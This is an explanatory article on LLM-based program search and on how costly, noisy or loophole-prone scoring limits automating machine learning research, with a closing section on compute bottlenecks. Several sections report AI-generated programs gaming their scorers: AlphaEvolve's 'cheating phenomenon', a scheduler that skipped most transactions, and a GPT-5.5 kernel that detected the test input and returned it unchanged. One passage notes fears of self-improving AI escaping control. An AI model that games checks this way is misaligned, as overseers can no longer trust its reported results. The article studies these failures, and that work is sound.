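# Cost and noise of evaluating machine learning ideas as a limit on automated program search

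## How program search works and what it needs from a scoring function

Program search improves computer programs by trial and selection. A large language model proposes many versions of a program, and ordinary code runs and scores each one. The search keeps the versions that score well, and the model modifies them. Since 2023, researchers have used the method to find new mathematical constructions, faster routines for computer chips and better rules for assigning jobs to machines in data centres.

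Machine learning looks like a natural next target for program search because its methods are programs too. An optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model during training, is a piece of code, and so is a complete training recipe. A loop that only proposes and scores programs might be able to improve machine learning itself, but most of the difficulty lies in the scoring.

### The loop, step by step

Program search produced its first new mathematics with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023). The researchers used it to search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, where no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. The researchers wrote a fixed program that goes through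 the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The language model rewrote only the short function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same value. In eight dimensions, the search found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known at the time.

Each FunSearch prompt contained two earlier programs, ordered by score, and the model wrote a third. Higher-scoring programs were more likely to appear. The system grouped programs with the same scores and drew a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. The results took about a million samples from the model.

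Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a more powerful successor and published its control loop as a few lines of pseudocode. Before the loop starts, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the model may change, and writes the scoring function. The loop then repeats six steps:

1. It samples a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs that serve as inspiration.
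2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions on how to propose a change.
3. The language model generates an edit, in the form of blocks of old code and the new code that should replace them.
4. A script applies the edit to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. The scoring function runs the child and returns one or more numbers.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

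Novikov and colleagues illustrate the steps with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an older version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model outputs an edit that makes the network deeper and swaps the optimizer for a variant that also keeps the network's weights small. The language model is used only in step 3, and ordinary code does the rest. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of programs from the database, the search did markedly worse on both problems they tried.

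*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) formulates the loop as a search for the program *p* that maximizes the scoring function *F*(*p*) within *T* rounds. The resources needed for each call to *F* limit how large *T* can be, and they are the biggest difference between the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the model rewrites | One Python function, 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
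| Time to score one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one CPU (an ordinary processor) | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators (chips built for heavy arithmetic) |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | None | Clear |
| Scores that the search can optimize | One | Several at once |

The rows on scoring time and samples are related, because a search that needs fewer samples can use more compute to score each one. A million candidates at 20 minutes each would keep one CPU busy for 38 years, so FunSearch was practical only where scoring was quick and many processors could share the work. A search that needs a few thousand candidates can use hundreds of times more compute on each, on the order of 100 compute-hours by Novikov and colleagues' estimate. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), otherwise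 fairly sceptical, found this drop in samples remarkable and wanted an explanation. Stronger models and fuller prompts probably explain part of it. The number has kept falling. The search system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* uses 100 rounds, and on ten of twelve datasets it needed a median of 31 to match the final score of an earlier system. Its feedback shows the model which part of a program changed which score, so each evaluation yields more information.

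### Four properties of a good scoring function

A scoring function is automatic when code alone produces the score, and lightweight when it takes little enough compute for the search to run it on every candidate. It is exact when the same candidate always gets the same score. It is faithful when a higher score means a better result on the problem the search is meant to solve.

The cap set problem has all four. The scoring function runs the candidate program, which returns a list of points. For any two points, exactly one third point would complete a line, so the function checks whether the list contains that point for each pair. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in about a second. If there are no lines, the score is the number of points. No human has to judge the result, the same program gets the same score on every run, and a larger valid set is what mathematicians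 want.

Few problems can be scored this reliably, even in mathematics. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and encountering a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well by exploiting loopholes in the scoring code. Some loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the code checked it only at selected points. A function could pass at all of those points and still be negative between them, so the score was automatic, exact and quick to compute but did not reliably measure whether the condition held.

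A score can also be inexact without doing much harm. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a recipe for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. The candidates in that search were randomized algorithms for finding such recipes. Novikov and colleagues ran each candidate from several random starting points and recorded the lowest count it reached and how often it got there, so its score depended partly on luck. But the code also rounded the numbers in each recipe to integers or half-integers, so that the recipe either multiplies the matrices correctly or fails. A correct 48-multiplication recipe is valid even if a lucky run found it, and anyone can check it.

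Georgiev and colleagues mostly had the language model write programs that search for constructions, instead of writing the constructions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it could, and received that construction's score. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of fast checks.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs automatic scoring, which excludes any task that requires experiments by hand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should be graded, because a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. For this reason, they judged theorem proving a poor fit for FunSearch. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch, where counting the touching pairs worked less well than a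 smooth score based on the distances between cylinders.

### What it takes to score a machine learning idea

A machine learning model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and shows the model data in small batches. After each batch, the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Researchers then compute the validation loss, which is the same measure on data the model did not train on. A low validation loss shows that the model has learned something general and has not just memorized its examples.

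A random number generator makes the random choices in a training run, which include the starting parameters and usually the order of the data. A number called the seed sets where the generator starts. Running the same recipe with a different seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different validation loss. (Some authors also call the starting program of a search its "seed program", which is unrelated.) Researchers measure the computing time a run uses in GPU-hours. GPUs are the chips that do most training, and eight of them running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours.

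The small public project *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) illustrates these terms. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a language model training setup that fits on a single GPU. An AI coding agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if a form of validation loss has improved, which allows about twelve experiments per GPU-hour. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), an agent working this way ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. So at this size the answer to the opening question is yes.

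Program search with a language model can change more than AutoML, the older practice of automatically tuning training settings and network designs. According to *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the older methods usually choose from a fixed space of settings or architectures, while a language model can rewrite the whole training program. Some commentators still described the newer approach as only AutoML, and both kinds of search do have the same scoring problem.

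A training run has some of the four properties. It is automatic, and its validation loss is graded. It takes little compute in Karpathy's setup only because the run lasts five minutes. It is not exact, since the result depends on the seed as well as the edit, and one run per edit cannot separate the two. A 48-step recipe found by luck stays correct, but a validation loss that was low by luck disappears when someone trains the model again. Whether the score is faithful depends on the target scale, meaning the model size, data and training length at which people want to use the finding. Karpathy's plan for large laboratories is to tune small models first and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, which implies that a result on a small model is not enough to show that an idea works at the target scale.

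Program search has had its clearest machine learning successes where it could avoid these problems. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by speeding up one arithmetic routine, which the scoring function only had to time. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) tell customers to provide an exact, deterministic scoring script. They cite the payments company Klarna, which says a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines and also improved the model. This is a customer's account in a vendor's announcement, without details of how Klarna scored model quality, but it suggests that the loop can work on real training code.

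### Loop, allocation rule and agent

Systems that automate this work differ in who or what decides which experiments to run. In a fixed search loop, the model only proposes changes, and a script decides which experiments to run, how many times to run them, and which changes to keep. For example, the script might test each change once, score them all the same way, and start the next round from the best one.

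Adaptive allocation gives some candidates more compute based on the results so far. The rule for doing this can be written before the search starts, and fixed search loops often include one. FunSearch splits its programs into separate populations. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs in the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those populations from a top program in a surviving one. AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages of increasing difficulty, so that weak ones drop out early.

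An experiment-planning agent is an AI system that decides which experiments to run, at what size, how often to repeat them, and what the results mean. It does this without a fixed list of steps, much as a doctor with a puzzling patient might choose a test, repeat it because the result looks odd, and eventually drop the original suspicion.

Existing systems do not always fit neatly into one category. In autoresearch, a coding agent chooses every change and can look things up on the internet, but Karpathy fixed the length of each run, the metric and the one file the agent can edit. This puts it closer to the loop than its name suggests. The word "agent" is a poor guide to who plans the experiments. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a coding agent, but it does not plan its own experiments. Davis says it is "in no sense an agent" for a different reason, which is that an agent must act on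 the world, as a thermostat does by turning on the furnace. Georgiev and colleagues say that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own search settings as it runs would be a step towards greater autonomy.

The distinction matters because some people hope to automate AI research with bounded tools instead of goal-directed agents. Kahn describes the fear behind this hope, that an AI system that keeps improving its own code and training could escape human control. A search loop stops when its budget runs out and returns a scored program that people can read and test before they use it. An agent that plans its own research pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means, so its developers have to trust its judgement as well as its output. Whether bounded tools are enough depends on whether a script can handle scores that take a lot of compute, vary between runs, and may not predict how larger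 models perform. If that requires judgement about what to run next, developers have a strong reason to use an agent.

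## Parts of machine learning that can be scored cheaply and exactly

Some AI development work, such as rewriting the code that multiplies matrices, assigns jobs to machines or answers users' requests, aims to use less time, memory or electricity without changing the model or the results. Scoring this work means checking that the output is the same and measuring the resources used. Neither step requires training a model, and both usually take seconds or minutes.

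### Faster code with the same output

A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Large matrices do not fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip, and engineers could spend months writing rules for choosing it. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for one kernel in Gemini's training. The scoring function ran each candidate on real chips and timed it. The search used half of the matrix shapes that the team had collected from the kernel's users, and the team tested the winning rule on the other half. The tile size does not change what the kernel computes, so a bad rule could only make it slower.

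The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the kernel takes up a small part of training. If a kernel uses a fraction *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by *f* × (1 − 1/*s*). With *s* = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.19, so a 1% saving means that *f* was about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. Saving 1% of a very large training run is still useful, but a large total gain would require many such searches, or a search over something that affects all of training, such as the optimizer, where scoring each candidate takes a training run.

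Novikov and colleagues report four infrastructure results, and in each one something other than the score kept the output correct.

| What the search changed | What it tried to reduce | What kept the output correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile-size rule for a Gemini training kernel | Running time on real chips | The rule cannot change the operation | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
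| Rule for ranking machines in Google's data centres | Unusable spare capacity, in a simulator | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip | Area and power | Verification methods and the chip's designers | Unnecessary bits removed |
| Attention code for running a model on GPUs | Running time | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert review | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |

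The data centre result is the best evidence that a score that takes little compute can be accurate. Capacity becomes unusable when, for example, a machine runs out of memory while its processors sit idle. The simulator replayed past workloads, and the team tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements across Google's machines after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. The circuit result is weaker evidence because the design tools Google uses later in the process found the same simplification independently.

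Engineers can make timings nearly exact. The benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) checks that the chip's clock speed is fixed and clears a cache between runs. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, recommends warming up the hardware and taking the best of several timings. Each timing takes moments, so repeating it uses little compute.

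### Program search in systems research

In *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley team applied program search to 11 problems from networking, databases and the software that runs AI models. They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days researchers spent setting it up.

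One of the strongest results is a faster load-balancing program for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each input. The program spreads copies of the busiest experts over the GPUs so that none is overloaded, and does it again when the load shifts. An open-source version by the AI company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished one from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. The search found a program that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The paper's text reports a fivefold gain over the lab's version, but its summary table lists a twofold gain.

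The other results were mixed. The search found a policy for renting cheap cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time, that saved 7% more on average than the best published policy. It only matched the best known method for copying data between clouds. It also matched the best known algorithm for ordering database transactions, probably because the language model had seen that algorithm in training. On a version of that problem with looser constraints, the search found schedules that were 34% shorter.

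The search did worst on weight compression, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. Its compressed model was about as small as the one from the researchers' existing method, but had 14.2% worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Candidates for this task change the model's output, so they can't be evaluated by checking for identical output.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method suits problems where the change stays within one small component, it is easy to tell which of two programs is better and whether they do the same job, and evaluation is fast and cheap. A search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, so if each took many hours and cost hundreds of dollars, the search could last years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their examples of workloads that are too expensive are weight compression and training across thousands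 of GPUs.

Most of the Berkeley team's own scores come from simulators, and the one for the expert-balancing problem has only 168 lines of code. A simulator is accurate only for the behaviour it includes, and the team had no worldwide fleet to confirm the results on. SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, the same team's follow-up on ten problems, reports a 13-fold speed-up in load balancing.

### How much the search contributes

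These successes don't show how much the search loop contributed, because a strong language model might write a good program without it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate search systems with two simple methods. The first sends a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, and asks for another 20. It starts afresh after ten rounds.

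They tested both methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search system, on four problems, and the second method did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

Changing the problem helped more than changing the search method. One of the nine problems asks for the smallest possible constant in an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large that came from human expertise.

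This seems to conflict with Novikov and colleagues' finding that AlphaEvolve did markedly worse without its database of earlier programs. They tested this on two problems, including the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Selection may matter more when a good answer takes many successive improvements than when the model can get close in one attempt.

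Gideoni and colleagues also tried ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one GPU for each. The second simple method matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of them.

Agent scaffolds are hard to score cheaply and exactly. A scaffold is a program that arranges several calls to a language model, for example to draft an answer and then correct it. Researchers score it by running it on a set of questions and counting the correct answers. The model answers differently each time, so the scaffold's score changes from run to run. One evaluation typically costs $1 to $10, so searches often use only about 100 answers per scaffold.

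In this experiment, the search methods scored each scaffold on 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, asked three times each, and the team tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated method, but by only about 5% for a handwritten scaffold that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which could explain the handwritten scaffold's drop. Much of the extra drop for the automated methods was probably due to luck, since a search over noisy scores tends to pick candidates that happened to do well. When the team scored the winners again on the 2024 questions, with ten repetitions instead of three, their accuracy was also lower than during the search.

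On the new questions, no automated method beat the handwritten scaffold. Reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers per question, over 20 times the usual cost. The team instead screened every scaffold cheaply and rescored only the promising ones. This found a scaffold that did about as well as the handwritten one.

### Randomness in the search

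Even when the score is exact, the result of a search varies between runs because the language model proposes different changes each time. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running three search systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks. Each run lasted 200 rounds, which makes 8,000 proposals per system on each task. The paper uses "seeds" to mean these separate runs of the search, not the seeds of training runs. Two of the tasks, copying data between clouds and scheduling work for language models, have deterministic scores, so all the variation there comes from the search.

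Oved and colleagues then worked out what score someone could expect with fewer proposals. Let *M*ᵢ(*t*) be the best score that run *i* has reached after *t* rounds. Someone who does *k* runs of *t* rounds uses *k* × *t* proposals and keeps the highest of the *k* values of *M*ᵢ(*t*). The researchers averaged this highest value over all possible groups of *k* runs out of the 40, which needs no new runs. If the 40 values are sorted from lowest to highest, the *j*-th is the highest in a random group with probability C(*j*−1, *k*−1) / C(40, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

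The ranking of the three systems changed with the budget. On the task of copying data between clouds, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40:

| System | Expected score with 1 run (thousandths) | Best score with 40 runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

The best way to divide a fixed budget into runs also varied between systems. With a tenth of the full budget on the scheduling task for language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. The ranking at 40 runs might also change if the runs were repeated, because each system's best of 40 runs is a single observation.

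These results also weaken the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, whose budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. For someone who only wants a better program, though, this randomness is easy to handle. If the score is exact and faithful, the best program from any run is a real improvement, and more runs can only help. With a noisy score, more runs also bring more chances to select a program that scored well by luck.

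### Scores that repeat but are wrong

More runs also bring more chances to find a fault in the scoring function. Oved and colleagues also used a task from *Barbarians at the Gate*, ordering database transactions. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the time the schedule takes to finish. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result, by running only one of the 100 transactions in each workload.

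The checker tested whether the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program also skipped about 45 transactions in one workload. EvoX's best program ran every transaction and scored 4,386. Rescoring the faulty programs would not expose the problem, because they pass every time. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it.

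Kernels have the same weakness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, re-examined a benchmark of 250 problems in which language models write GPU kernels that should run faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The original tests used only random inputs between 0 and 1. One problem asks for ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. It passed with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

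Zhang and colleagues added tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also turned on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, a one-line change that the original comparison had left out. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than the library on average. On problems that chain several operations together, nearly all of the drop came from turning on the faster mode. The models had only five attempts per problem and no search loop. A search with thousands of attempts would have had far more chances to find a loophole.

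Most kernel checks allow small numerical errors, so a kernel that gains speed by computing with fewer digits can still pass. *CuTeGen* (2026) reports that language models often speed up kernels this way, so the researchers inspected every kernel by hand.

Finding such faults takes skill and time, but a corrected checker works for every later candidate with almost no extra computation. Noise takes more computation to handle, because each new candidate needs its own repeated runs.

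### Where cheap and exact scores end

Program search suits the parts of AI development where a candidate has to reproduce a known output or meet a condition that code can check. These include kernels, compilers, chip circuits, job scheduling, load balancing and much of the code that runs finished models. Changing an optimizer, network design, training data or training recipe produces a different model, and there is no correct output to compare it with. In these cases, Google Cloud tells customers to train each candidate, score it on data not used in training, and re-validate the winners. It also recommends keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes, which is enough for a very small training run, and running longer ones only for promising candidates.

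Some work can be scored exactly only in part. Weight compression and low-precision arithmetic reduce the compute a model needs but also change its output slightly, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. A script can time training code, but it has to train a model to measure quality. Klarna's search for faster training code kept bit-exact reproducibility, meaning that the same run gives exactly the same result each time, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*. This makes a score repeatable, but a different seed would still give a different score.

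Faster kernels and schedulers reduce the compute needed for every training run, including the runs that score a new optimizer. But with savings like Gemini's 1%, scoring an optimizer takes almost as much compute as before.

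## What it costs to score one idea

A kernel takes seconds to score, and a new optimizer takes at least one training run. A simple division shows what this does to a search:

candidates scored = compute budget / (cost per run × runs per candidate)

The number of runs per candidate is 1 if the search tries each idea once. Repeating every run with several seeds makes one lucky result count for less, but it divides the number of ideas the budget can cover by the number of seeds.

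### What 10,000 GPU-hours buy

Ten thousand GPU-hours is eight GPUs running for 52 days. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price for Nvidia's H100 chip, that costs $20,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a frontier-scale model, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours.

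| One run | GPU-hours per run | Candidates, one run each | Candidates, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test of 10 seconds on one GPU | 0.003 | 3.6 million | 720,000 |
| Training run of five minutes on one GPU | 0.08 | 120,000 | 24,000 |
| Training run of three hours on eight GPUs | 24 | 416 | 83 |
| Training run the size of GPT-4.5's | 86 to 396 million | 0 | 0 |

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates. The budget easily covers that many with kernel tests or five-minute training runs, but not with three-hour runs on eight GPUs. The same budget would run GPT-4.5's training cluster for 6 to 15 minutes. With kernel tests, the language model costs more than the GPU time, since 3.6 million proposals at one cent each would cost $36,000.

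Searches that score real training runs test far fewer candidates. *LLMZero* (2026) compares methods for finding reinforcement learning recipes, which are used late in training to teach a language model from rewards. The two simplest methods, random search and grid search, each used eight full-length training runs. The LLMZero system and a more autonomous agent had at most 16 iterations. The researchers also limited the agent to 700 GPU-hours because its language model calls cost 73 times as much as those of LLMZero's scripted workflow. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents, including OpenEvolve, and gives each one 100 steps per attempt at a task.

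*AIM* (2026) treats automated research as a search with a limited budget, in which getting reliable evidence about an idea uses much more of the budget than coming up with it. One response is to prefer candidates that train quickly. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this in an agent for machine learning engineering tasks. It ranks candidates by *G* × (*t*/*L*)^*w*, where *G* is the result on a scale from 0 for the worst so far to 1 for the best, *t* is the running time and *L* is the time limit. A negative *w* penalizes long runs. If *w* were −0.1, a four-hour run would need a *G* about 15% higher than a one-hour run to rank equally. This saves compute but works against ideas whose benefits only appear after long training.

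### A hundred compute-hours per candidate

Novikov and colleagues consider 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At that rate, a search with 3,000 candidates would take 300,000 compute-hours, 30 times the budget in the table, and would cost $600,000 if these were H100 hours at $2 each. The actual cost would probably be lower, because AlphaEvolve drops weak candidates after tests that use less compute.

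A university group could rarely afford to test 3,000 candidates at 100 GPU-hours each, though the whole search would use at most 0.35% of the compute that went into GPT-4.5. But 100 GPU-hours trains only a small model by a leading laboratory's standards. If each candidate needed a run 1% the size of GPT-4.5's, testing 3,000 would take 30 times the compute that went into GPT-4.5.

### Why slow runs limit depth

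A search is limited by evaluation time as well as compute, because each improvement has to wait for the score of the one it builds on. The number of successive improvements is at most the duration of the search divided by the time one evaluation takes. More machines let the search try more alternatives at each step, but they don't allow more steps unless they make each evaluation faster.

A 30-day search can run 8,640 five-minute evaluations one after another, 240 three-hour evaluations, or seven 100-hour evaluations. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication programs took 15 mutations to develop. At 100 hours each, evaluating 15 successive mutations would take 62 days, even if every one succeeded at the first attempt.

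Novikov and colleagues handle long evaluations by splitting each one across many machines. This works well when an evaluation consists of independent parts, such as the same program started from many random points. With 100 machines, a 100-hour evaluation of this kind takes one hour. A training run is harder to split because each update to the model starts from the parameters produced by the previous update. Extra GPUs can share the work within an update, but the updates still happen one after another. Fifteen successive runs as long as GPT-4.5's would take at least three and a half years.

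Slow evaluations are therefore worst for searches that need long chains of improvements. On the scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. If each evaluation required a slow training run, only the short searches would finish in a reasonable time.

### The example of neural architecture search

Researchers faced the same costs years before language models could write training code. Neural architecture search automates the choice of a neural network's layers and how they connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. They trained each proposed network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and used its accuracy on 5,000 others as the controller's reward. Over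 time, the controller proposed better designs.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the search took three to four weeks, which is 400,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours, or 30 to 40 per network. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, close to that of the best human designs at the time. Each GPU trained only 16 networks in a row, so the search was shallow despite its size. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller in parallel. Each copy updated the shared parameters as soon as its own eight networks had finished, so none had to wait for the slowest.

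*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reduced the computation by fixing the overall layout by hand and searching only for a small building block, which could be repeated to make larger networks. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. (The paper's footnote gives 2,000 "GPU-hours", but the unit should be GPU-days.) Some of the saving came from newer chips, and the researchers estimated that the method itself made the search about seven times more efficient. They then used the block in a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. This network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best human design, with 28% less computation. Random choice from the same options did only slightly worse than the trained controller, so much of the success came from the options that humans had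 picked.

A larger saving came from no longer training each candidate from scratch. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) explains that the early methods trained a network, recorded its score and threw its parameters away. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) instead built one large network that contained every candidate, so each candidate could reuse parameters that others had trained. They report that their search needed 1,000 times less compute than standard architecture search. The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) needed a single GPU for less than four hours.

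| Search | GPU-hours | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 400,000 to 540,000 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues | 48,000 | 2.65% (small version) |
| Pham and colleagues | About 1,000 times fewer than standard search | 2.89% |
| *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* | Under 4 | 2.82% |

The compute required fell about 100,000-fold in three years, and the results remained good. This is encouraging for program search, but the biggest saving came from sharing parameters among candidate architectures, which is possible because they are parts of one larger network. A new optimizer or training recipe changes how the parameters are learned, so reusing parameters from another candidate's training would skip the process being tested.

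### How much laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies spend most of their development compute on work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to these final runs at each of three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
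|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder covers testing ideas, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released. The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that included projections, and Epoch AI had to assume how the company spread some of its research costs over time. The pattern still looks solid because it holds for companies of very different sizes.

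Even OpenAI could afford few large tests in 2024. The 90% of its budget that didn't go to final training runs was about $4.5 billion. If scoring one candidate cost 1% of what the company spent on final runs, or $5 million, that would pay for about 900 candidates. Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 and reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for all its compute in 2026. But a larger budget pays for more large tests only if it grows faster than the cost of the training runs.

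### Whether better ideas can replace experiments

A laboratory that can't run more experiments might still progress faster by choosing them better. Program search has already done this on a small scale, since AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch did. Economists and forecasters disagree about how far this can go in their debate over a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional chips. Sceptics argue that researchers have to test new algorithms and tests take compute, so a fixed stock of chips limits the pace, however many AI researchers there are.

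Tom Davidson sets out this objection and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection relies on a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour by humans and AI systems, all set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *Y* cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|). One estimate for US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, at −0.1 it is 1,024 times, and at 0 there is no limit.

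Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in labour. They also cover additional workers but not smarter ones. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and run smaller ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

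A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer of these experiments, as the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, but it is weaker against a milder form, in which small experiments work for many ideas but miss some of the most valuable ones.

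A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, progress would slow without larger runs, even if experiments were free. The newsletter leans towards the view that compute strongly limits progress, but its forecast is close to Davidson's. It gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year, and Davidson gives 10% to 40% for roughly the same event.

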